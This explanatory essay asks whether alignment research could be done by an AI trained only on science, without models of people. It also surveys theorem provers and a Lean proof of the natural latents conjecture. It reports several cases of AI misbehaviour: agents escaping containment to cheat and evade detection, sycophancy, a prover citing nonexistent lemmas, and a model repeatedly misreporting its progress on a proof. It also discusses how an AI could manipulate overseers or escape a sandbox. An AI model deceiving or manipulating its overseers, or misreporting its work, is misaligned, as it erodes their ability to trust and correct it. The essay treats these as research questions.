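# Which parts of AI alignment research could be done by a science-only AI without models of humans

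## The proposal for an AI that knows science but not people

A science-only AI is a proposed AI system that developers would train on mathematics, science and engineering while keeping it from learning about people. The hope is that it could be very capable but still bad at deceiving people, because deception takes some knowledge of them. Evan Hubinger (2020) objected in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that such a system could not help with alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Whether he was right depends on how much of alignment research needs knowledge of people.

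AI alignment research exists because developers don't write out a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They choose a training signal, let an optimization process adjust the system until it scores well, and then find out how it behaves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the developers state the goal badly or incompletely, and the system pursues a reading of it that nobody meant, much as a taxpayer can follow the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In goal misgeneralization, the stated goal may be good, but the system learns a different one that produces the same behaviour during training and testing, so the difference shows only after release. Both failures get worse as systems become more capable, because staying switched on and gaining resources help an agent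 achieve almost any goal.

Researchers used to argue this mostly from theory. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* cited incidents from the preceding months in which AI agents broke out of their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated on cyber attacks that nobody had asked for. To address such problems, some alignment researchers train systems on human feedback, others examine the internals of trained networks to see how they compute, and a few prove theorems about idealized agents.

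A human model is whatever a system has learned that lets it predict what people approve of, prefer, believe or do. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give the example of a program that reads descriptions of outcomes and accurately predicts whether a person would say yes or no to each. A human model need not be a separate part of the system or have been put there on purpose. Having one is a matter of degree. Most systems fall somewhere between a program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself, which learns almost nothing about people, and a language model trained on web pages, which learns a great deal. Kumar and Garrabrant also distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures that stand in for it, such as approval or what looks good to a busy reviewer, which are what human models predict.

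### The case for leaving people out

Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagine a city that wants a very capable AI system to design its mass transit. The engineers run the system in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, first on invented city data and then on more unusual data. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. The city must then decide whether to build one.

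They answer that it depends on whether the system had a human model. The city can check designs only by human judgement. A system that knows nothing of human judgement can pass that check mainly by producing a good design, whereas one that has learned what reviewers approve of can also pass by making a bad design persuasive. As an invented example, suppose half of all the designs a system might put forward are good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the designs that pass are good. If the system learns to make bad designs so persuasive that reviewers pass 80% of them, the share of good designs among those that pass drops to 53%, barely above the 50% among all designs.

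The city has lost what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit. They say a human model raises the mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) between the system's outputs and the audit. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. As the student's mark rises, it reveals less about what the student knows. Sycophancy in chatbots (telling users what they want to hear) looks like a mild present-day case. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) count it as misalignment.

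Some bias towards fooling people remains even without human models, because engineers who reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again are selecting for designs that get past them. But this selection happens only when the engineers check a design, while a system that optimizes against its own model of the reviewers does so all the time. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore expect the bias to be much weaker without human models.

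Their other main argument is about ordinary bugs. Even with a correct theory of safe AI, a team may implement it wrongly, and the system's knowledge then affects its behaviour in ways nobody planned. They argue that it is better for this knowledge to be about puzzles than about what people care about. Their toy example is a flipped sign, which makes a system pursue the opposite of its objective. OpenAI later had almost exactly this accident while tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, and the same bug reversed another term in a way that happened to keep the text fluent. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The output could match what people disliked so precisely only because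 the training signal contained that information.

Human models also increase the risk of manipulation. If a system goes wrong and starts to hide its activity or look for gaps in its overseers' security, it will do so more effectively with a good psychological model of them. Kumar and Garrabrant think only a small change separates a system that models people accurately from one that uses the model against them. They add that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be capable of suffering, and that a system built to predict goal-directed people could develop goal-directed parts of its own, though they expect the last effect to be small.

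This argument is about safety, and the authors acknowledge that it leaves usefulness open. Suppose an AI solved the problem of proving theorems, or of manufacturing things atom by atom. "Then how do we leverage this solution", they ask, to bring about a better future? Giving such a system to everyone, or to a few people, would not obviously lead to a world that anyone would choose. A human or another system without human models would first have to turn useful tasks into exact tasks that make no reference to people. It is also unclear whether any task is entirely free of information about people, since even an abstract puzzle carries traces of whoever designed it.

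Some safety research without human models already existed in 2019. The proposal lists formal accounts of agents that do not resist interruption, measures of an agent's side effects, methods of containment, and MIRI's work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how ideal agents should reason and decide. Most of this work was theoretical, and the proposal calls for engineering to go with it.

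### STEM AI and the claim against it

Hubinger, also at MIRI, turned the idea into a training proposal that he calls STEM AI. Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. As they do so, they use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a network is computing, to make sure that the model reasons only about those problems.

Hubinger asks four questions about each of his eleven proposals: whether people would like a system that pursued the training objective perfectly, whether training produces a system that pursues it, whether a leading team could use the method without losing its lead, and whether the finished system does the jobs that people want advanced AI for. His assessment of STEM AI is mixed. He thinks that the best possible problem-solvers of this type would probably acquire instrumental goals that set them against humans,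 so safety depends entirely on the sandbox. The sandbox could also fail, because a model that thinks only about permitted subjects might still build a second model that does not. However, he expects the absence of human models to make unwanted agency easier to prevent, since modelling an agent tends to make a system more like one. He leaves open how expensive training would be, which depends partly on how much theorem provers rely on human writing. STEM AI's work on protein folding or nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and perhaps a strategic lead that would help with aligning later systems.

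Hubinger's objection concerns using the first advanced AI to help align the second. He writes that, unlike every other approach on his list, "STEM AI can't be used to do alignment work". Its safety guarantees come from its "not modeling or thinking about humans in any way", and he counts aligning other AIs with humans as thinking about humans. A STEM AI might be capable of learning about people and doing alignment work, but a developer who let it do so would lose the reason for trusting it. Hubinger states the claim without qualification, so it covers all alignment work.

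If Hubinger is right, technology from a STEM AI could make it much easier for others to build advanced AI, with no matching progress on making that AI safe. He sees one possible way to avoid this, which is to use the STEM AI to develop whole-brain emulation, the running of a human brain's processes on a computer. He says it is quite unclear whether that would work or help.

Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues are developing, is a different proposal because it leaves out agency rather than knowledge of people. Its predictor is supposed to have no aims of its own but still model how others plan and deceive.

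### Garrabrant and Shah on what the plan is worth

In February 2021 Garrabrant discussed the idea with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and a transcript was published that August. Garrabrant tentatively made three claims: a system might become extremely good at problems such as those of physics without modelling people, building it that way might be safer than the alternatives, and a system that could do only this might be enough to get the world through the dangers of advanced AI. He gave the last claim a small but not negligible probability, and thought the three together still deserved a lot of attention. Shah was more pessimistic about each, "but not by much". AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, convinced him that machines could do some superhuman science without learning about people. But he would have bet against a machine developing general scientific reasoning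 that way, because learning reasoning from humans is so much easier than discovering it from scratch.

Shah also thought that treating human models as a yes-or-no question led people to say wrong things, and he suggested a scale from 0 to 10. In his view, a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task, and much less on the source of its training feedback. His example was iterated amplification, a scheme in which people with AI helpers break hard questions into easier ones, and each new system learns from the result. A physics system trained this way could end up knowing little about people, while a system for sales or marketing would know a lot about them however it was trained.

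Garrabrant got him to amend this. Feedback on results can be nearly free of information about humans, as when it only records whether a prediction matched a measurement. Process-level feedback, which rewards a system for how it reached an answer, carries more, because nobody has a standard of good reasoning that is independent of the people applying it. Shah guessed that it might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted to making up, but add only 1% for a system that does sales. Overseeing how a system thinks is one of the main hopes for making it safe, but it also teaches the system about its overseers, which makes it harder to combine with the protection of keeping the system ignorant of people.

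By 2021, Garrabrant's reason for caring had shifted to what an inspector could detect. He thought that with twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models its overseers in order to serve them from one that models them in order to manipulate them. He therefore wanted to rule out all human modelling, since that boundary would be easier to check. He accepted the drawback that a system with no human guidance on how to reason must develop its own methods, through something like evolution, and may end up with ones that nobody understands.

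Shah agreed that a science-only system looked the less risky of the two at somewhat above human level, but at far higher levels the science-only version made him "way more scared". He argued that a system with goals would seek resources, so it would study the outside world and discover people. It could then learn about them quickly and act against them. Garrabrant replied that he did not want anyone to run such a system forever. He saw it as a way to get something else, perhaps brain-scanning technology or enough computing power to run a safer method directly.

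They still preferred different paths. Garrabrant thought every known plan was likely to fail, so he wanted to explore one whose risks people had hardly examined, in case they turned out to be lower. Shah thought ordinary training with good oversight had a fair chance of working. Judging the plans as a whole and not just by their risks, he rated the oversight route more than two orders of magnitude better. They disagreed mainly because they had different expectations of how well people could oversee an AI system's thinking, which both based on intuition.

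An audience member asked where decision theory belongs, a question that bears closely on Hubinger's claim. Reasoning about agents in general involves no particular human, and it might be a large part of what alignment needs. Garrabrant found it already scary, though less so than reasoning about humans. Shah would have forbidden it, along with anything else a system could use to plan a betrayal. A developer who took his advice would keep agent foundations from the system, even though the field doesn't involve modeling people.

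### Four steps of a research result

Alignment work is broad, so it is easier to make claims about individual results than about the whole field. Each result takes four steps: someone chooses the question, defines its terms, solves it, and judges whether the answer serves the purpose. Knowledge of people may be essential to some of these steps and irrelevant to others.

The transit network illustrates the four steps. First, the question comes from residents who lose hours in traffic and a council that wants to do something about it. Second, somebody defines a good network as the one with the lowest average journey time within a given budget. Third, the problem is solved by optimizing over streets, costs and a table of trips, which a system with no knowledge of commuters can do. (The table does record what people do, which is the sort of leak that Kumar and Garrabrant warn about.) Fourth,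 somebody notices that the winning design has no stops in an outlying district where few households own a car, which the optimization would not have revealed. A science-only AI could do the third step here, perhaps very well, if people did the other three.

The same division applies to the safety research that Kumar and Garrabrant listed as free of human models. The research is not about people, but the researchers who did it knew a lot about people when they decided which properties of an agent were worth defining.

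A problem can be formalizable and still require a model of humans. It is formalizable if someone can state it so exactly that a machine can check a proposed answer without human judgement. For a finite list of plans, let p(x) be the probability that a certain woman, Maria, approves of plan x. A machine can prove that some plan on the list has a p(x) at least as high as every other. Although this statement refers to Maria's approval, the proof needs no information about her, because the statement holds for every possible p. The question of which plan that is can be stated just as exactly, but to answer it the machine needs the values of p, and for the real Maria those come only from asking her or from a model of her.

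Conversely, some questions that don't involve people have answers a machine cannot check. One example is which clusters of molecules in a detailed simulation of pond water are agents. A machine cannot check the answer because nobody has agreed on a definition of an agent that settles such cases, and it is far from obvious that knowing more about people would supply one.

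## Theorem provers and the human writing they learn from

Mathematics is the obvious place to start building a science-only AI, if one can be built, because a program can check a proof without human judgment. Some provers (AI systems that write proofs) have started from only axioms. Others have solved problems that had been open for decades, but those provers started from language models, which learn from human writing.

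### How a program can take the judge's place

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a formal proof against a small set of rules. In Lean, a proof assistant that many AI researchers use, definitions, theorems and proofs are all code, and Lean keeps a list of the goals that a proof still has to reach. To prove that 0 + n = n for every natural number n, a user can enter a command for induction, which replaces this goal with two smaller ones: that 0 + 0 = 0, and that if 0 + n = n, then 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1. The first follows from the definition of addition. For the second, the same definition turns 0 + (n + 1) into (0 + n) + 1, and the assumption that 0 + n = n turns this into n + 1. The list is now empty, so Lean accepts the proof. If a step doesn't follow, Lean returns an error message.

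This gives a training signal that needs no human judge. A prover proposes steps, Lean checks them, and when they complete the proof, training makes similar steps more likely. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes such a loop in AlphaProof. AlphaProof combines a language model with the learning algorithm of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go.

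In Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, a system could get a bad design past its reviewers by making it persuasive. Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how persuasive it is, so a prover gains nothing from learning what reviewers like. Using Lean also partly avoids the problem Garrabrant raises, that process-level feedback carries information about the people who give it, because Lean checks every step against fixed rules. Those rules determine only whether a step is valid, not whether it is promising or whether the theorem was worth proving.

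### Starting from axioms

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a prover given only the axioms of one area of mathematics. Minimo is a language model that starts with random weights, so its untrained output would be gibberish. The software around it therefore allows only symbols that can lead to a well-formed statement. Minimo generates conjectures, tries to prove them and trains on the results, aiming for conjectures that are hard but that it can still prove. Most early attempts fail, but a failed search usually proves something along the way. For example, a search for a proof that 2 + 1 = 0 might derive 2 + 1 = 3. Training then treats that result as if it had been the goal. Without this step, Minimo ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

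Poesia and colleagues ran Minimo for five rounds of 200 conjectures each in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. In group theory, the average proof of Minimo's own conjectures grew from 2.67 steps to 5. Minimo also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and a teaching game for Lean, neither of which it had trained on. But its conjectures became harder mostly by becoming longer. The group theory conjecture with the longest proof was little more than the identity element, a group's counterpart of the number 1, multiplied by itself several times. Minimo also can't reuse theorems it has proved, so every proof starts from the axioms, which can make proofs exponentially longer.

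The prover in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) does build on its own theorems. It works in propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and" and "if ... then", with three axioms and one rule of inference. After each round it selects general theorems that it can't reliably prove again, and it can then use each one as a single step in later proofs. Over six rounds it found tens of thousands of theorems and kept 38 of them as steps. Its discoveries covered 30% of a set of 30 textbook problems. OpenAI's 2025 language model GPT-5 solved about 23% at its highest reasoning setting with one attempt per problem, and did better when given the 38 theorems as lemmas. Ota and colleagues don't claim that their prover is stronger in general. Propositional logic is a very simple system, and they leave open whether the method would work in set theory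 or even in first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists".

The most impressive results without human proofs came from geometry. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, sampled nearly a billion random sets of geometric premises and used a symbolic engine to derive more than 100 million different theorems with proofs. They then trained a language model from scratch on these proofs, mainly to teach it to add a new point or line to a diagram, which the engine couldn't do. When the engine gets stuck, the model adds a point or line and the engine tries again. The combined system, AlphaGeometry, solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The engine alone solved 14, and the best earlier program solved 10.

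AlphaGeometry still depends on human choices. People wrote the engine's deduction rules, supplied a menu of constructions such as taking the centroid of a triangle, and translated the test problems into the system's language. But these choices give the system no information about what anyone believes or wants. AlphaGeometry is a good example of what Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, except that it works only in plane geometry. Excluding combinatorial geometry, a quarter of the Olympiad's geometry problems since 2000 didn't fit its language, including those about geometric inequalities.

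### Starting from human text

AlphaProof covers much more of mathematics and uses much more human material. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that DeepMind pretrained the network on 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) of code and mathematics. The network then learned from 300,000 examples of a proof state paired with the next step, before it practised on 80 million statements in Lean, according to the survey. Google DeepMind produced these statements by autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical writing into Lean, using its general-purpose language model Gemini and starting from about a million problems. AlphaProof then found proofs or disproofs by search, and Lean checked them.

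At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. An improved AlphaGeometry solved a geometry problem, which brought the combined result to a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

By 2026 DeepMind's researchers had put a general language model at the centre of their proof search. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, in which copies of Gemini write and revise partial proofs, Lean reports the errors, and AlphaProof tries to fill the gaps. An evolutionary search selects which partial proofs to develop further. The system solved nine of the 353 open problems it was run on from a catalogue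 of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars, and two of the nine problems had been open for 56 years. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public collection of number sequences and their known or suspected properties.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried simpler versions on the nine Erdős problems. A plain loop of Gemini and Lean, without AlphaProof or the evolutionary search, solved all nine, although it cost more on the hardest ones. AlphaProof on its own solved none. Most of the system's strength therefore seems to have come from the large language model, the component that has learned the most about people. The comparison is limited because the full system had already solved these nine problems, and the plain loop had 100 attempts at each. Smaller Gemini models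 in the same loop also solved none. They presumably learned from similar text, so success may depend more on size and general ability than on knowledge of people.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe Aletheia, another DeepMind system, which relies on human writing even more directly. One part writes a proof in ordinary language rather than Lean, another looks for mistakes, and a third revises. Feng and colleagues explain that Olympiad problems need only standard school theorems, whereas research draws on a vast literature, so they trained Aletheia to search the web. Without search, the underlying model often invented papers to cite. Aletheia produced all the mathematical content of one research paper, and it resolved four open questions autonomously in a run on 700 Erdős problems. Feng and colleagues call most of the solved problems "quite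 elementary" and claim no major advance. Another problem listed as open was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team.

Formal checking matters more with provers like these, because language models also learn to sound convincing. In failed attempts, AlphaProof Nexus often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. It also labelled some lemmas as established results from the literature, but Tsoukalas and colleagues found that those results didn't exist. A referee might accept a confident citation, but Lean still counts the lemma as unproved.

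Lean can't check whether a formal statement is the one a mathematician meant. In two of the Erdős problems, the word "density" was ambiguous. AlphaProof Nexus found proofs for one meaning, people then corrected the statements, and it solved the corrected versions too. It also solved a question from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, but for real-valued functions, and Green had to explain that he meant complex-valued ones. Gergely Bérczi, the first research mathematician to use the system, chose suitable problems, validated solutions and helped write readable versions of the proofs, according to Aarhus University, where he works. Of the four steps, the machine did the solving, and people did most of the choosing, defining and judging.

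A program can pose the question instead of a person. AlphaProof Nexus also proved a graph theory conjecture that a program called Graffiti had proposed in 1996.

### Is human text convenient or necessary?

The strongest of these provers are not science-only. Human text may only make training easier, in which case a machine could become just as capable without it by using more computation. Or a machine may be unable to learn general mathematics any other way, which would make a science-only mathematician impossible or at best very weak.

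One reason to think that human text is necessary is that mathematics doesn't specify a goal the way Go does. Machines could learn Go by themselves because it has a starting position and a winner. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but as Poesia and colleagues point out, nothing in the rules of mathematics selects a conjecture to work on. Provers that generate their own practice problems can narrow to a few topics. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that this tended to happen with the Self-play Theorem Prover, even when its starting statements were diverse.

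However, the experiments that started from axioms were tiny. Minimo attempted 1,000 conjectures in each field. The prover by Ota and colleagues took about 1.4 million proof steps per round, which is very little computation by modern AI standards. AlphaGeometry trained on 100 million theorems and did far better, though in a field where a symbolic engine could do most of the deduction. A company that already has a capable language model has little commercial reason to pay for a large experiment without one. The weak results of the experiments that started from axioms may reflect a lack of funding more than a limit on what such systems can learn.

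A science-only AI could still learn from human writing, such as textbooks, journals and libraries of formal proofs, as long as it learned little about people from it. AlphaProof's own network comes fairly close to this, since it trained on code and mathematics. It reached medal standard at the Olympiad but solved none of the nine research problems by itself. The network was small, with 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), so its failure on those problems could be due to its training data, its size or both. A fair test would train a much larger network on similar data. For now, a science-only AI that is good at contest mathematics looks feasible, but whether one could do research across mathematics is still unknown.

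Another objection is that good science needs a human perspective, because somebody has to see which results matter. The evidence from provers is mixed. Ota and colleagues found a theorem whose use isn't obvious to a human reader, but GPT-5 needed it and one other theorem to prove a textbook result that it had failed to prove unaided. AlphaGeometry's proof of a 2004 Olympiad problem didn't use one of the premises, which showed that a more general theorem was true. Machines can evidently find useful mathematics without having a mathematician's taste. But a prover with no model of humans would have to let people judge which results matter to them, and that could be slow. Feng and colleagues note that for most research results, only a few experts can judge novelty and significance, and a prover that produces tens of thousands of theorems would need a lot of their time.

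### What problem sets give away

Even a prover that never trains on ordinary prose can learn something about people from the problems it is given. Trinh and colleagues noticed that theorems discovered by humans tend to be symmetrical, while their random ones mostly weren't. A system trained on human problems could learn this preference. It could also learn that contest problems nearly always have short solutions, or infer that people count in tens from a collection full of puzzles about decimal digits. A problem file can also contain direct information about people. The Lean file that AlphaProof Nexus received for one Erdős problem included Erdős's name and a comment with the web address of the source.

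Developers can remove names and comments, and a taste for symmetry wouldn't help a system deceive anybody. Facts like these might move a prover from 0 to 1 on Shah's scale from 0 to 10. A prover could learn more about people from alignment problems. If it received a hundred theorems to prove about agents that accept shutdown, or about overseers who check the work of more capable systems, it could infer from the statements alone that somebody intends to oversee such systems and worries about what they might do.

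## The natural latents conjecture: a machine proof in agent foundations

In August 2026 David Lorell published a Lean proof of a conjecture in agent foundations, after working on it with language models for about a month. Sixteen months earlier, he and John Wentworth had offered a prize for a proof. They later announced a proof of their own, but it failed because of an error. The conjecture is stated entirely in terms of probabilities, so a science-only AI ought to be able to work on this kind of alignment problem.

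### Concepts that two agents must share

Two agents can make identical predictions and still think in different terms. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask what conditions guarantee that one agent's concepts can be translated into the other's. This matters for alignment because people who want to instruct or inspect an AI system need to translate between its concepts and their own. In practice, different agents' concepts overlap a lot. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the concept before they hear the word.

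Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two things, X and Y. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, something the agent doesn't observe directly. For example, X and Y could be the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium, and the latent variable could be the temperature. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one region by observing the other (mediation), and an observer can work out the temperature from either region alone (redundancy). Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties a natural latent.

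Suppose that Alice's latent is natural and that Bob's satisfies at least mediation. Then Bob's latent determines Alice's. X and Y each determine Alice's latent on their own, so they share the information in it. Given Bob's latent, X and Y share no further information, so Bob's latent must already contain Alice's. In the temperature example, Bob's latent must include the temperature and may also include more, such as the position of one molecule.

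The converse also holds. If Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, no matter which latent he chooses, hers must be natural. Bob could use X as his latent, because someone who knows X has nothing left to learn about X from Y. He could also use Y. Alice's latent must therefore be computable from X alone and from Y alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X and Y, though they may disagree about other things. Many pairs of variables have no natural latent, even an approximate one.

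### Two definitions and a conjecture

Real cases satisfy these conditions only approximately, so the definitions need a measure of error. Information theory measures error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. H(Λ|X) is the uncertainty about the latent Λ that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. I(X;Y|Λ) is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, on average, for someone who already knows Λ.

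A latent is a stochastic natural latent with error ε if

- I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ ε (mediation),
- I(Λ;Y|X) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X|Y) ≤ ε (redundancy).

For a deterministic natural latent, mediation stays the same and redundancy becomes stricter:

- H(Λ|X) ≤ ε and H(Λ|Y) ≤ ε.

Under the stochastic definition, someone who knows X can learn almost nothing more about Λ from Y, whereas the deterministic definition requires that X determine Λ almost exactly. The difference is noise in Λ, meaning the uncertainty that remains even when both X and Y are known, since H(Λ|X) = I(Λ;Y|X) + H(Λ|X,Y).

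A reader of one of Wentworth and Lorell's posts suggested an example in which whether a mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples both depend on the temperature. Suppose that both change at about the same temperature. The exact temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, because someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin. It isn't a deterministic natural latent, because neither observation reveals the exact temperature. But whether the temperature is above or below the threshold is a deterministic natural latent, and it is the only information the two observations share.

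Wentworth and Lorell preferred the deterministic definition. Their earlier post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* showed that deterministic natural latents are approximately unique, meaning that any two over the same variables are nearly the same up to relabelling. The stochastic definition allows irrelevant noise. If Alice adds a private coin flip to a stochastic natural latent, the result is still a stochastic natural latent, but Bob can't know how her coin landed. The March 2025 version of their paper used the stochastic definition, so it had to assume that the two agents' latents were related only through the observations. When they posted the September version, they called this assumption an "ugly and confusing caveat".

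However, stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data, because a researcher can look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted a guarantee that wherever there is a stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good. This is easy to show when the error is zero, because the values of X and Y then fall into matching blocks, X and Y are independent within each block, and the block's label is a deterministic natural latent.

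The conjecture extends this to the approximate case. For given X and Y, let S be the smallest total of the three stochastic errors that any latent can achieve, and D the smallest total of the three deterministic errors. In the form Lorell eventually proved, the conjecture is that there is a constant C such that D ≤ C × S for every pair of variables with finitely many values.

### Two coins that nearly agree

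Let X be a fair coin flip, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who knows one has 0.469 bits of uncertainty left about the other, so the two share 0.531 bits of information.

A latent that reveals X with probability λ and is otherwise blank has a mediation error of (1 − λ) × 0.531 bits, because X and Y still share 0.531 bits of information when it is blank. Someone who knows X learns nothing more about the latent from Y, so one redundancy error is zero. The other is λ × 0.469 bits. At λ = ½, the errors total 0.5 bits. Under the deterministic definition they total 2.5 bits, because even someone who knows both coins can't tell whether the latent is blank, which adds one bit to each redundancy error.

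The table compares it with other latents. The first three are functions of X and Y, so they have no noise and their errors are the same under both definitions. The last two rows list stochastic errors.

| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy, given X | Redundancy, given Y | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (always the same value) | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
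| Whether both coins are heads | 0.007 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.476 |
| X with probability ½, otherwise blank | 0.266 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.500 |
| Noisy vote | 0.059 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.269 |

The copy of X is the best deterministic latent, so D is 0.469. Every deterministic latent that isn't constant has redundancy errors that total at least 0.469, and the constant one has a mediation error of 0.531. The latent that sometimes reveals X has a total error that is a weighted average of 0.531 and 0.469, so it is never lower than the copy's for any λ.

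The noisy vote does much better. When the coins agree, it takes their shared value 96% of the time and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, it is a fair coin flip. Its total is 0.269 bits, and the best deterministic latent's total is about 1.75 times as large. The conjecture is that this ratio has a single upper limit for all X and Y, however many values they have.

### The proofs that failed

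On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. One early idea was to round the latent. Suppose X and Y are two batches of 200 flips of a coin, and the latent is the coin's unknown bias. Neither batch is enough to determine the last digits of the bias, so rounding them off makes the latent easier to determine from either batch. But it also weakens mediation, because the batches still share some information about the removed digits. A proof based on rounding would have to show that a good cut-off always exists, and nobody proved this. Another contributor sketched a similar argument and gave it to Gemini, which couldn't complete it either.

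In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof of the conjecture, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They first resampled the latent, drawing a new one from the distribution of Λ given X and ignoring Y. The new latent depends on Y only through X, so one redundancy error drops to zero, and they believed they had shown that the other errors grew only by a small factor. They then took a latent whose errors could not all be reduced at once and showed that merging some of its values made it deterministic, with a constant of 9.

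Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the prize, and decided to study the announced proof and improve its constant. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). They spent several more days making sure, and with Lorell's help strengthened their counterexamples until these showed that resampling could multiply the error without limit. They also found a bug in their high-precision arithmetic software and had to switch programs.

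The original authors tried to repair the step by conjecturing a general replacement, which Lorell refuted numerically. They proved a narrower version after an evening's work with a language model, but it wasn't enough to rescue the theorem.

By January 2026 Gillen and Harwood had good evidence that the conjecture was true, but no proof. In long computer searches, the largest ratio they found between the deterministic and stochastic errors was about 1.82 for variables with two values. For variables with three values it was about 1.79, apart from a few higher results that came from failures of the search.

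One of their plans used the simple latents from the coin example. A constant latent has a total error of I(X;Y), and a copy of X or Y has a total error of H(X|Y) or H(Y|X), so D is never more than the smallest of these three numbers. The conjecture would follow if S were always at least some fixed fraction of that smallest number, but a reader pointed out a counterexample. Let X and Y be long strings of random bits that share their first half and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a perfect natural latent, so S is zero, but all three numbers equal the length of the shared half. Their other main idea was to treat a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones, but the resulting bound was useless in some cases. They said an automated theorem prover might solve the problem "in the next year or two".

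### A constant of 1771

Lorell's proof, which took seven months, shows that C = 1771 is large enough for all finite X and Y. He declined to write it out in prose, joking that it was not fit for "even impolite human company". When a reader asked why such a simple statement was so hard to prove, he said he had no idea. He hadn't gone through the details carefully, which he called both a drawback and a selling point of using Lean.

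A constant that large has little practical use. If X and Y share one bit of information, a constant latent has a total error of one bit, so a guarantee of 1771 × S is informative only if S is below about 0.0006 bits. With 2 in place of 1771, the guarantee would be informative whenever S was below half a bit.

Other people quickly joined in. One contributor reduced the constant to 698 with help from Claude Fable, an Anthropic language model, and a later contribution brought it to 96. Another contributor reported that the best possible constant is at least 1.948. Earlier searches had found ratios of only about 1.8, so they had missed the worst cases. Lorell wanted a nearly optimal constant both to use the theorem and to understand it. He argued that if the true value is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on mechanisms that have little to do with why the theorem is true.

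One contributor would have preferred a different theorem, in which the deterministic latent's mediation error cannot exceed the stochastic latent's and only the redundancy errors may grow. Someone who said the discussion was above their head posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. The counterexample uses the latent that sometimes reveals X. With λ = 0.01 in the coin example, this latent has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. The constant latent narrowly fails the new condition because its mediation error is 0.531 bits. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times as much, and reducing λ can make this ratio arbitrarily large. The contributor accepted that this version was false and began looking at a weaker one.

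Another researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable to prove the same conjecture. The model claimed a similar result with a large constant, but when he asked for a formal version, it kept reporting for a week that it needed only a few more sessions. It had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and he gave up because he couldn't tell how much of the work was real, which Lorell could check with Lean.

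### Whether Lean checked the right statement

As with the ambiguous Erdős problems, Lean couldn't check whether the formal statement was the intended one, and small differences can matter a lot. The conjecture is that one constant works for every pair of variables. If a formal version let the constant depend on the variables, it would be almost trivial, because for any particular pair with a nonzero S, the ratio between D and S could serve as the constant.

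In *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026) found this kind of mistake in a Lean project on sets of whole numbers without evenly spaced triples. The original theorem had an absolute constant, but the constant in the Lean version could depend on the set.

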